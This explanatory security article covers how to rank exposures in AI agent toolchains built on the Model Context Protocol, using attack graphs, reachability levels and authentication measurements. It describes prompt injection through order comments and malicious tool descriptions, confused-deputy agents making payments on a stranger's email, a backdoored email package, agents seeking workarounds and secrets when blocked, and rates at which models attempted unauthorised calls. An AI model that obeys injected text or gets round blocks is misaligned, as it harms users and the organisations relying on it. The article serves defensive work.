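# Ranking AI Agent Exposures by What an Attacker Could Reach

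## Agent toolchains and the exposures found in them

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other programs. An email agent, for example, can search the mailbox, attach a file and send the message, whereas a chatbot only drafts the text. An agent toolchain consists of the agent and the tools, servers, configuration files and credentials it uses, any of which can give an attacker a way in. A security team with limited time has to decide which openings to close first, and a sensible order depends on what an attacker could reach from each one.

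*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, lists the usual parts of an agent system: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agencies hold that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of their scenarios, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a single low-risk tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

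### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database search or a command that sends a message. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. By July 2026, according to the MCP project (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

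The host is the AI application a person uses, such as a code editor or desktop assistant. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools or data. It can be any size and run anywhere, so a twenty-line script on a laptop can be a server. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that talks only to that server. In an example from the MCP documentation, the editor Visual Studio Code creates one client for a server run by Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another for a file server on the user's machine.

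Suppose a support engineer asks an assistant why order 4417 failed. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes the messages that follow.

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs.
2. The host passes the available tools to the model.
3. The model picks one, say `find_order`, and fills in the argument `4417`.
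4. The client sends a `tools/call` request with that name and argument.
5. The server queries the orders database, using a password that it holds.
6. The result returns through the client to the model, which uses it to answer the engineer or to choose another call.

At step 5, the server acts on the text using its own password, whatever rights the engineer has in the database. Step 6 carries a different risk because the model reads the result as text. If a customer typed instructions into the order's comment field, the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them.

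A person could stop a bad call between steps 3 and 4. The specification recommends, but does not require, that someone always be able to refuse a tool call, and host developers decide what form the interaction takes.

### Reading a configuration file

The host reads its list of servers from a configuration file, usually written in JSON, a plain-text format. The invented file below lists three servers and follows the layout in VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*.

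```
 1  {
 2    "servers": {
 3      "orders": {
 4        "type": "stdio",
 5        "command": "python",
 6        "args": ["orders_server.py", "--read-only"],
 7        "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "not-a-real-password" }
 8      },
 9      "diskCleaner": {
10        "type": "stdio",
11        "command": "sudo",
12        "args": ["python", "disk_cleaner.py"]
13      },
14      "buildLogs": {
15        "type": "http",
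16        "url": "http://builds.example.com:3000/mcp"
17      }
18    }
19  }
```

A risk signal is an observable feature of a configuration that changes the expected harm or the ease of attack. Each of the three main signals appears once in this file.

| Line | Meaning | Risk signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Open the file and its list of servers; some hosts use the heading `mcpServers` | None |
| 3, 9, 14 | Names that a developer chose for the servers | None |
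| 4, 10 | Transport: the host starts the server as a local child process and exchanges messages through its standard input and output | None |
| 5 | The command that starts the server, here the Python interpreter | None |
| 6 | Arguments: the script to run, and an option specific to this script | None |
| 7 | Environment block: values that the host hands to the server at start-up | Exposed key |
| 11 | `sudo` starts the program that follows with administrator rights | Elevated privileges |
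| 12 | Arguments to `sudo`: the program that receives those rights | Read with line 11 |
| 15 | Transport: the client reaches the server over HTTP | Network transport |
| 16 | The server's address and port | Read with line 15 |
| 8, 13, 17–19 | Close the entries and the file | None |

Some real files leave out an entry's `type` line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treats such an entry as stdio, according to Anthropic's reference. An HTTP entry can also hold an access token in its `headers` field, so one entry may show two signals.

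A safer version of line 7 replaces the password with a reference such as `${input:db-password}`. VS Code then prompts for the value when the server first starts and stores it securely. The VS Code reference warns, "A personal configuration file is not a secret store."

Signals in the file show a team where to look, but the file also leaves out details that the team has to find elsewhere. The option on line 6 restricts the script to reading, but anyone who copies the password on line 7 and can reach the database can log in directly with all of the database account's rights. Line 16 gives an address but doesn't show who else can connect to it or whether the server requires a login.

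### Exposures and vulnerabilities

An exposure is any condition in a toolchain that gives an attacker a usable starting point or step, whether or not the software has a bug. If the file above sits in a shared folder, line 7 is an exposure, even though Python, the database and the editor all work as intended.

In security work, "vulnerability" usually means a weakness in a product. Many known vulnerabilities have a public identifier, called a CVE, which a team can use to look up the affected versions. An exposure belongs to a particular installation. An attacker can't use a vulnerable program they can't reach, but they can use a readable password, which will never receive a CVE. The consultancy Kroll's *What is Continuous Threat Exposure Management?* describes a similarly broad search for exposures, covering misconfigured assets and security controls as well as other weaknesses.

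Some official documents use "vulnerability" more broadly. *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides vulnerabilities into software flaws, security configuration issues and software feature misuse.

A software flaw is an unintended error in design or coding. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes one such flaw, CVE-2025-49596, in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers under development. The program accepted unverified input, which let attackers run their own code on the machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

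A security configuration issue arises when someone uses settings that weaken the software's security, such as running an MCP server with its login switched off. The definition requires a setting that someone could change through the software itself. The NSA notes that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely. If an implementation has no setting to turn authentication on, the weakness is in its design.

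In feature misuse, an attacker turns a useful function against its users by breaking an assumption about trust. The NSA describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious second server. The malicious server's tool descriptions, which the model reads to choose tools, steered the agent into exposing the user's messages. Under the Model Context Protocol's design, servers should not be able to "see into" one another, and the attack did not require this because the agent read text from both. The feature worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that tool descriptions would be honest.

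Configuration issues and misuse can be hard to tell apart, because people can switch many features on and off. Scarfone and Mell treat a bad value as a configuration issue if the setting changes only security, as with an email program's anti-phishing filter. If the setting turns a whole feature on or off, as with the display of HTML in emails, they treat the weakness as misuse.

The MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub is hard to classify under that rule. The NSA reports that users gave it blanket access to act on their behalf, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. If a developer needs the agent in only one repository, narrowing its access would change only security, so the broad access looks like a configuration issue. But a developer whose agent moves code among twenty repositories would lose that feature,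 which points to misuse. The NSA blames the lack of fine-grained controls, which suggests a design problem. Each NIST category has its own scoring system, so the label affects how the exposure is scored as well as who can fix it, but not what the attacker could read.

In discussions of ranking, severity is how bad a weakness is in itself, judged by how easily an attacker could exploit it and what the exploit would do. Likelihood is the chance that an attacker will use an exposure in a given setting and period. Impact is the harm that follows if one does. Risk combines likelihood and impact for a particular organisation. If two companies run the same flawed server, one with invented test data and the other with its customers' orders, the flaw is equally severe at both, but the second company faces more risk because an attack there would do more harm.

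### Where ranking fits

Patching cannot remove every weakness from a system. Scarfone and Mell argue that a system may have no known software flaws on a given day, but it always has configuration issues and opportunities for misuse. Their example is the number of failed logins allowed before an account locks. A limit of one gives the best protection against password guessing, but it also locks out anyone who mistypes once and lets an attacker block every account with a single wrong guess at each. One system can have dozens or hundreds of such weaknesses, so a team needs to decide which to address first.

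Continuous threat exposure management (CTEM) is a routine for ranking exposures and acting on the ranking. The research firm Gartner defines it as processes and capabilities for continually evaluating the "accessibility, exposure and exploitability" of an enterprise's assets (quoted by Hammoudeh, 2023, for IBM). O'Reilly's *The CTEM Framework* describes five stages: scoping sets the boundaries and context, discovery finds potential threats, prioritisation ranks the risks, validation checks them, and mobilisation organises the repairs.

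Ranking is therefore the third stage, and it can only order what the first two have found. CSO Online's *Your CTEM program is probably ignoring MCP. Here’s how to fix it* (2026) applies the cycle to agents. It recommends that scoping name developer workstations, AI coding environments and MCP configurations as assets worth protecting. For prioritisation, it proposes the three signals in the table above. It adds that keys also turn up in the instruction files that agents read, which a search limited to configuration files would miss. These are a practitioner's working rules, and the article gives no measurements of how well the signals separate serious exposures from minor ones. Validation can correct the ranking, because a team that tests its top items may find that some give an attacker no further access and move them down.

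### Why inventories miss MCP servers

Discovery tends to start from an asset inventory, and MCP servers are often missing from it. As CSO Online points out, a developer can install one from a public package registry in twenty seconds, without a change ticket. The record of that installation sits in a file on the developer's machine. The VS Code reference lists five locations where other applications keep such files: one each for Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and Windsurf, and two for Cursor. VS Code can read all five, but by default it reads only Copilot's.

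Network scans miss stdio servers, which run as child processes on the user's machine, where remote machines cannot reach them. Scans can reach HTTP servers, but these are hard to recognise. They may also change ports, so the NSA advises scanning repeatedly and comparing each scan with the last.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) shows how much work it takes to find MCP servers, even on the public internet. The servers have no predictable port, and Padilla combined eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries and internet-wide scan databases, to confirm 640 in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third of four runs, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, about 72 hours later. Padilla attributes this to rapid deployment without security review. Other causes are possible, such as hosting that suspends idle servers, and the figure covers only internet-facing servers.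 Even so, a monthly inventory of a population like this would miss many new servers and still list many that had disappeared.

A server can also change while its name stays the same. CSO Online describes postmark-mcp, a package that connected AI assistants to an email service. Its publisher released fifteen legitimate versions, then one with an extra line of code that copied every outgoing email to an outside address. Around 300 organisations were affected before anyone noticed. An inventory that recorded the package's name without its version would have shown no change.

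## Attacker impact as the basis for ranking

In May 2026, CSO Online proposed ranking exposures by attacker impact, asking: "What can someone actually do from this exposure, and where does it connect?" According to the article, older vulnerability programmes broke down as company networks grew more complex, and teams ended up fixing the problems that drew the most attention rather than the most dangerous ones. With agents, a team should know, for instance, whether a compromised agent would have permission to wipe a server. The article gives no formula, so each team has to decide what to count.

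Attacker impact is everything an attacker could read, change, run or spend by using an exposure, including through any further access gained. A full statement of it has four parts, which the table lists for the database password in the earlier configuration file, assuming that file is in a shared folder.

| Part | Meaning | The password in the shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | What the attacker has before using the exposure | An employee's login that can open the folder |
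| Steps available | What the attacker can do next | Copy the password and log in to the database |
| Assets reached | The data, systems and money at the end of those steps | The orders database, and anything that trusts its contents |
| Actions possible | What the attacker can do to each asset | Read orders and change them |

Leaving out the attacker's starting position or possible actions can mislead readers. Without the starting position, a password that twelve colleagues can read looks the same as one on a public website. Without the actions, a login that can only read orders looks the same as one that can rewrite them.

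### A reach graph with six nodes

Security researchers have long drawn attacks as graphs, in which nodes are states or positions and edges (arrows) are steps between them. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, credits Phillips and Swiler (1998) with the term "attack graph". *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied the method to configuration. Its nodes are machines, accounts and security groups, and an edge means that whoever controls one node can control the next. Alice's desktop has an edge to her account because she logs in there, and her account has an edge to each machine she administers. If an administrator removes Alice from a group, the matching edge disappears.

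The same method works for an agent toolchain. Let each node be either a position an attacker can hold or an asset paired with an action, such as "read orders". Give each node *u* a value *v(u)* of zero or more, with zero for positions that are worth nothing in themselves. Let *R(s)* be the set of nodes an attacker can get to from a starting node *s* by following edges, including *s* itself. The attacker impact of an exposure that puts someone at *s* is then

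*I(s)* = the sum of *v(u)* over every node *u* in *R(s)*.

Each node counts once in the sum, however many paths lead to it. *ATAG* (2025), which applies attack graphs to agent applications, instead scores a path by its final goal. Summing over nodes suits a ranking of exposures better because an attacker keeps whatever they gain along the way.

Suppose the assistant that looks up orders can also email customers. The server's script is still read-only, but the password gives access to a database account that can write data. Anyone who can open the shared folder can also reach the database over the network. The values below are invented.

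| Node | Value | Edges lead to |
|---|---|---|
| File: the attacker can read the shared file | 0 | Read orders; Change orders |
| Comment: the attacker's text is in an order's comment field | 0 | Agent |
| Agent: the agent follows the attacker's instructions | 0 | Read orders; Send email |
| Read orders | 30 | None |
| Change orders | 20 | Comment |
| Send email as the support desk | 40 | None |

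An employee who starts at File can use the password to read and change orders. A comment is part of an order, so the employee can also plant text there, and the agent may follow it and send email. The employee can therefore reach all six nodes, and *I(File)* = 30 + 20 + 40 = 90. A customer who types into the comment field starts at Comment. Through the agent, the customer can read orders and send email, but can't change orders because the script only reads, so *I(Comment)* = 30 + 40 = 70.

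Now the team makes the database account read-only, which removes the edge from File to Change orders. The employee can still read orders but can no longer plant a comment, so they can no longer reach the agent or its email. *I(File)* falls from 90 to 30. The edge led to an asset worth 20, but removing it lowers *I(File)* by 60 because that asset was the only way from the file to the agent.

Other repairs remove other edges:

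| Repair | Edges removed | *I(File)* | *I(Comment)* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Make the database account read-only | File to Change orders | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Take the password out of the file | File to Read orders; File to Change orders | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Leave comments out of what the model reads | Comment to Agent | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The password ranks first among the exposures, but repairing the comment field would reduce the attacker's reach the most. Working down the ranked list can therefore be a poor way to choose repairs. A team with a graph can recompute it for each repair it is considering.

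The model uses simple reachability, so it cannot represent a step that depends on two tools at once, which is a limitation that matters for agents. The customer, for example, would see the stolen orders only because the agent can also send email.

### The confused deputy

The edge from Comment to Agent differs from the edges that start at File because the agent acts with its own rights, and the customer never obtains a password or logs in to anything. Security specialists call a program in this situation a confused deputy.

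The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

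Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, which it could not keep apart. The code was correct until the company granted the extra permission, so the weakness came from a change in configuration.

An agent often holds several sets of rights at once. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but does not say that the task was read-only, and the finance agent pays using a valid credential. The payment service can check the credential but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this problem as an authorised agent being put to an unintended use. The stranger only had to send an email, while Hardy's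 user had to give the compiler an explicit file name.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable". The model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. David C concludes that the impact of a prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

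The graph should therefore give anyone who can put text in front of the agent every edge that leaves the agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a permission graph in which the agent has its own edges, separate from those of its users. If user A has no edge to user B's calendar but the agent does, A may be able to reach the calendar through the agent. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a product manager who connects one agent to email, customer support, two issue trackers and a data warehouse. Text planted in any of them could lead the agent to take data from the rest, including systems that the attacker has no way to contact.

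An agent's reach can extend through other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it to act on its behalf. If the second agent accepts such requests, the graph needs an edge between the two, and the first agent's reach grows to include everything the second can do.

A check outside the model can limit that reach. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a call's specific amount or destination is allowed before the call runs. Mellafe Zuvic then built such a check, which compares each call with a list that the operator keeps out of the model's reach. In testing,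 an injected request to redirect a payout to an attacker's account succeeded without the check and failed with it, and none of 48 prepared attempts to bypass the check worked. A graph of a system with this check should have an edge from the agent to "pay an approved account" but none to "pay any account".

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a server that relays requests to another company's service. An attacker can gain access in a user's name by exploiting consent the user gave earlier.

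### The argument for ranking by reach

The case for putting attacker impact first runs as follows:

1. Repair time is scarce.
2. Exposures differ greatly in what they open.
3. A team can estimate reach from configuration.
4. So reach should order the work.

Suppose two servers return build logs, run the same code and have the same settings in their MCP entries. Neither requires a login, and each offers a tool that returns any file its account can read. The demo server runs in an isolated container with made-up logs, so the loss from an attack is scored at 1 point. The release server's account can also read the key that signs the company's software. An attacker with that key could send customers altered versions, a loss scored at 100 points. The weakness is equally severe on both servers, but the release server ranks first by attacker impact.

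That repair time is scarce is the easiest premise to accept. Dunagan and colleagues studied an organisation with 197,631 machines, and their graph had about 4.5 million edges. Over ten rounds, their system proposed 9,000 changes, each to a single edge or a group of edges, and the reviewers judged 1,745 of them practical. The review took less than three hours, but that covers only choosing the changes. Even a trivial change takes time, because someone has to check with the people it affects. For agents, as CSO Online points out, the repairs fall to developers, who see MCP servers as a way to speed up their work. The premise fails for a team with six exposures and a free week, because the team can repair all six.

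#### When everything looks critical

The two servers differ greatly in what an attacker could reach through them, but exposures in a real network may not. When Dunagan and colleagues sampled 1,000 machines as starting points, 981 led to more than 1,000 other machines each. Ranking those starting points by reach would put nearly all of them at the top. Agents can produce the same result, because every exposure that leads to an agent with access to every system has the same enormous impact.

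The best reply is to rank edges as well as starting points. In the same study, the exposures gave an attacker similar reach, but the repairs differed greatly in how much of that reach they removed. The number of sampled machines that led to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after the first round of changes, and to 41 after ten. A few edges accounted for most of the danger, such as administrator rights granted to groups of thousands of accounts.

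This reply solves only part of the problem. Dunagan and colleagues doubt that the last 41 could be reduced to zero, since accounts with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere. Likewise, a company may want one agent to work across all its systems. If the team can neither narrow that agent's rights nor keep untrusted text away from it, the exposures that lead to it stay tied, and the team can't use reach to decide which to repair first.

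#### How well configuration predicts reach

The MCP file is not enough to distinguish the two build-log servers, because they differ in file permissions and in what the signing key can do. Dunagan and colleagues needed records of logins, a scan of administrator rights on every machine, and network logs to link the two. They also had to assume the worst case, that any login they saw in eight and a half days would happen again, because a login creates an opening only while a user's credentials are on the machine.

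Agents add a further difficulty because their behaviour varies from run to run. Errico and colleagues note that nobody can determine beforehand the exact sequence of tools an agent will call. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models in which the rate of attempting an unauthorised call ranged from 0% for one of Google's larger models to 100% for a small OpenAI model. The rate also varied with the wording of the attack. GLM-4.7 attempted the call in 28% of trials when the planted text was crude and in every trial when the text presented the call as part of the user's task. These were attempts in a test environment, not completed thefts, but they show that a rate measured for one model or wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

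Variation in which calls an agent makes matters less for estimating reach than it seems to, because the graph records every call the agent could make, and that set stays the same. An upper bound is also more reliable than a measured rate when an attacker can keep rewording the text. The drawback is that switching to a model that resists injection well doesn't lower the estimate, since the graph stays the same.

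The bound can also be too low. Errico and colleagues describe agents that read secrets while fixing a problem and look for workarounds when blocked. An agent that can run any command on a laptop might find and use a password that no configuration file mentions. The list of tools doesn't bound such an agent's reach, so the team has to start from everything the agent's account can read or run.

#### Asset values are guesses

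The 40 points for sending email and the 100 for the signing key don't come from any measurement. Some methods don't assign values. *MemSentry* (2026), for example, measures the share of a system's components that an operation affects, directly or through other components. In the six-node graph, that share would be six out of six from File and four out of six from Comment. But counting components gives a demo log and a signing key the same weight, so it leaves out most of the difference between the two build-log servers.

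Many comparisons don't depend on exact values. An employee can reach everything from File that a customer can reach from Comment, so File has at least as much impact whatever numbers the team chooses. The choice between repairs depends on whether sending email is worth more than changing orders. If it is, leaving comments out of what the model reads removes more total reach than taking the password out of the file. The value of reading orders doesn't affect this comparison. A team can settle a single question like that by asking the people who run the support desk.

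Rough levels can also replace points. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) adapts NIST guidance into high, medium and low impact, with indicators such as large-scale data theft for "high". Levels help people agree, but they produce ties. When two exposures give an attacker access to unrelated things, such as payroll records and a large cloud budget, whoever runs the business has to decide which loss is worse, because neither levels nor graphs can settle it.

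#### Impact without likelihood

Some evidence supports the step from the premises to the conclusion. Dunagan and colleagues compared their graph method with rules of thumb that consider each account or group separately. One rule removed administrator rights from groups with many members and many machines, and another limited powerful accounts to a single machine. With both rules in force, an attacker could still reach over 1,000 other machines from more than 240 of the 1,000 sampled, compared with 41 under the graph method. They judged the methods by reach, so the comparison shows that a team can reduce reach best by looking at the whole graph, but not whether the organisation would suffer fewer or smaller attacks.

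The serious objection to ranking by impact alone is that it overrates unlikely attacks. In *MESA* (2026), a study of the channels agents use to exchange messages, attacks on internal channels succeeded about 70% of the time in one arrangement but needed the strongest attacker. Attacks on the channels that outsiders could reach more easily succeeded 5–18% of the time. A ranking by damage alone would put the internal channels first, even if no likely attacker could reach them.

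One response is to put a probability on every edge. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) did this for a reconstruction of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The researchers multiplied the impact at each node by the probability of an attacker reaching it. They set the probability of exploiting each device to zero, one device at a time, to see which repair reduced the expected impact most. The same three devices ranked as the most serious under two scoring systems. But the probabilities came from scores for known software vulnerabilities, and a password in a text file has no such score. Even for the power grid, the researchers had no realistic data on the network links and assumed that every link worked.

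*FASHION* (2019), a method for placing network defences, needs only a rough judgement of each step's probability. It ignores steps below a threshold and treats all the others as certain to succeed. This keeps far-fetched paths from dominating a ranking, but it also deletes them, so an unlikely path to the signing key would have no effect on the ranking.

The best reply to the objection is to compare the likelihoods of two exposures instead of estimating a probability for every step. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by impact, so the exposure with the higher impact ranks first unless the other is more likely by a factor larger than the ratio of their impacts. Suppose the demo server faces the internet, the release server is open only to the office network, and an attack on the release server would have 100 times the impact. An attack on the demo server would have to be more than 100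 times as likely for that server to rank first. A team can often judge whether that is plausible without knowing either probability.

The shared file has an impact of 90 and the comment field 70, so a factor of 1.3 is enough to reverse their order. The comment field probably belongs first despite its lower impact, because any customer can type into it, while only employees can open the folder. The team can therefore use reach to sort exposures into broad bands, but within a band it has to consider who could start the attack and how easily. If the team can't determine that, it can only guess at the order within the band.

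## Network transports, reachability and authentication

When two exposures fall in the same band of attacker impact, their order depends on who could start an attack and how easily. For an MCP server, the transport is the first evidence of both, because it limits who can send the server a message.

### stdio, streamable HTTP and SSE

A stdio server has no network address, so only the host that started it as a child process can call its tools directly.

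Under streamable HTTP, the server runs as an independent process that can serve many clients at once. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to offer a single address, such as `https://example.com/mcp`. The client sends each message to that address in its own POST request. The server replies with one JSON object or a stream of updates that ends with the result.

Model Context Protocol's original HTTP transport, from November 2024, used Server-Sent Events (SSE), a web technique in which a server keeps a reply open and adds messages to it. The client received messages through this open reply and sent its own to a separate address. In March 2025, the protocol replaced this transport with streamable HTTP, which still uses SSE for some replies. The July 2026 revision schedules the old transport for removal, but configuration files may contain `sse` entries for some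 time. A team can rank these by the same rules as `http` entries, since both servers listen on a network port.

### The ladder of reachability

A server labeled "HTTP" may be reachable from only one laptop or from anywhere in the world. A five-level scale of reachability separates these cases.

| Rung | Who can send the server a message | Typical arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Same process | The host that started the server | stdio |
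| Same machine | Any program on the computer, including other users' programs | HTTP, listening on 127.0.0.1 |
| Same local network | Any device on the same Wi-Fi or office network | HTTP, listening on 0.0.0.0 on a laptop |
| Company network | Any device in the company or on its remote-access service | HTTP at an internal address |
| Whole internet | Anyone | HTTP on a cloud platform with a public address |

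The name of the top rung is a simplification. A stdio server is a separate process, but only the host that started it is connected to the other end of its channel.

Moving a server down this table adds edges to it in the reach graph from more starting positions, so more people can try to attack it. The edges that leave the server stay the same, so an attacker who gets in can do no more than before. The company rung can be large. On a network like the one Dunagan and colleagues studied, with nearly 200,000 machines, an attacker who controls any one of them can contact every server that accepts requests from the whole network.

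### 127.0.0.1 and 0.0.0.0

A computer usually has several network interfaces, such as Wi-Fi, a wired port and a loopback interface that carries messages between programs on the same machine. When a server starts, it binds to an address, which determines the interfaces it listens on. A server bound to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, receives messages only from its own machine, while one bound to 0.0.0.0 listens on every interface.

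The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has advised developers since its first version to bind local HTTP servers only to 127.0.0.1, but many haven't done so. In *Threat Research*, a June post for the security company Backslash, Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025) analysed the code of thousands of publicly available MCP servers that people run on their own machines. The most common problem, with hundreds of cases, was binding the server to 0.0.0.0. They called this "NeighborJack" because a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi could use the tools on a developer's laptop. Dozens of servers let a caller run any command on the machine. Several had both problems, so anyone on the same network could have taken control of the computer without logging in.

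Press reports made this finding less clear. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Protocol Is Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2025) gives the number of servers analysed as over 7,000, while SC Media reported that more than 7,000 were exposed to the internet. But Naamnih and Ginzburg read code and did not scan the internet, and the NeighborJack cases were on the local-network rung. "Hundreds" out of 7,000 could mean anything from about 3% to 14%. The count also covers programs rather than running copies, so a server that ten thousand developers use counts the same as one that nobody has installed.

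A team can't tell from the host's configuration file whether a server is listening only on the loopback interface or on every network interface. The host can connect to `http://localhost:3000/mcp` whether the server is bound to 127.0.0.1 or to 0.0.0.0. Someone has to check the server's own settings or list the machine's listening ports.

A server bound to 0.0.0.0 can also fall on different rungs, depending on the network around it. It may be unreachable from outside a laptop with a strict firewall, but it is open to the internet on a cloud machine with a public address and no firewall. Inside a container, a server often has to listen on 0.0.0.0 to receive any outside traffic, and the container's port settings then determine who can connect.

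### Why reachability is not enough

Reachability determines whether an attacker's request arrives at the server. Authentication checks who sent the request and determines whether the server acts on it. Authorisation then determines what that caller may do.

An HTTP server can use no authentication, or it can require a static token or API key, which is a fixed secret that the client sends with each request. It can also use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing its password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the OAuth sequence, which runs roughly as follows.

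1. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it with the status code 401.
2. The client learns from the server which login service to use, and opens that service in the user's browser.
3. The user signs in and approves the access.
4. The login service gives the client an access token for this particular server.
5. The client includes the token in every request, and the server checks it each time.

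Suppose a company can set up its `buildLogs` server in four ways:

| | No login | Login required |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to the office network** | A visitor on the office Wi-Fi can read the logs | An attacker needs a place on the network and a valid credential |
| **Open to the internet** | Anyone who finds the address can read the logs | An attacker needs a valid credential or a flaw in the login |

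All four servers use HTTP, so transport alone does not distinguish them. Authentication alone would rank the two servers without a login equally, although far more people can reach one of them. Microsoft uses the term "exploitable misconfiguration" for public exposure combined with weak or missing authentication and authorisation.

The two conditions can also change separately. kagent, a framework for running agents on clusters of machines, has no authentication by default, and neither does AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Neither is open to the public by default. Microsoft points out that if someone exposed kagent, an anonymous user could give orders to its agents. One change to a network setting is enough to expose it, and the person who makes the change may not know that the application relied on the network to keep strangers out.

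A missing login matters more when the server acts with its own permissions. Microsoft found exposed servers that gave unauthenticated callers access to ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories, because the servers carried out each action with their own permissions. If such a server holds a database password, anyone who can call the server can use that password without seeing it.

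A team can place its own server in the table by sending a request with no credential from a device on each rung. It should try both a harmless tool call and a request for the list of tools, because a server may require a token for only one of them. The team should also check whether the address starts with `http` or `https`. The client sends its token with every request, so over unencrypted `http` anyone who can read the traffic can copy and use the token.

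### How many servers require a login

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the largest count in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each one the message used at the time to open an MCP connection. They identified 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found that one was not an MCP server.

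Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,312 (29%) used a static token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues then examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Open servers are often harmless, so the team has to check what each one exposes before ranking it.

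Padilla reports a much higher figure from July 2026, when 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. The paper's discussion section calls this the "rate of unauthenticated servers", but it may overstate that rate because a server without OAuth may still require a static token or an API key. The paper counts servers that let a caller use tools with no credential in only one run, where 106 of 464 (22.8%) did so.

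The way the sample was selected also raises the 91.8% figure. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error, so many servers with a properly enforced login were never tested. The paper states that testing covered only servers with no authentication requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 106. Many servers may accept the opening message from anyone and ask for a credential only when the client calls a tool. A static token does not always provide much protection, since tokens were often predictable or empty among the servers in Padilla's published and pending advisories.

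| Source | Servers counted | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No authentication | 40.55% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No OAuth | 69.55% |
| Padilla | 464 servers in one run | No credential needed to call a tool | 22.8% |
| Padilla | 414 tested servers from four runs | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Microsoft | Number not published | Severely insecure, with unauthenticated access to sensitive internal data and functions | 15% |

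Padilla's sample has fewer servers with OAuth than Zhou and colleagues', but it has fewer that are completely open. The studies found their servers in different places and tested them differently, so the figures don't show a trend between the two.

Microsoft's 15% comes from signals that its cloud security product, Defender for Cloud, collects from customers. Microsoft doesn't explain how it judged a server "severely insecure". The figure is lower than Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%, as one would expect, since a demonstration server with no login counts as unauthenticated but gives no access to sensitive data. Microsoft's measure is the closest of the three to what a ranking needs, but the hardest to check.

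#### When the login has flaws

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth for login and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. On 114 of them, anyone could register a new client program and choose where the login service would send the result of a login. If a victim followed an attacker's link and approved the request, the attacker could take over the victim's access.

The 119 were not typical of servers with OAuth, because better-protected servers were more likely to be excluded. Zhou and colleagues began with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets client programs register themselves. They dropped 316 because strict company access controls prevented testing, and also removed duplicates and servers that failed to respond. Another 32 advertised OAuth but required no authentication, so a team should test whether a server requires a login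 and not rely on what it advertises.

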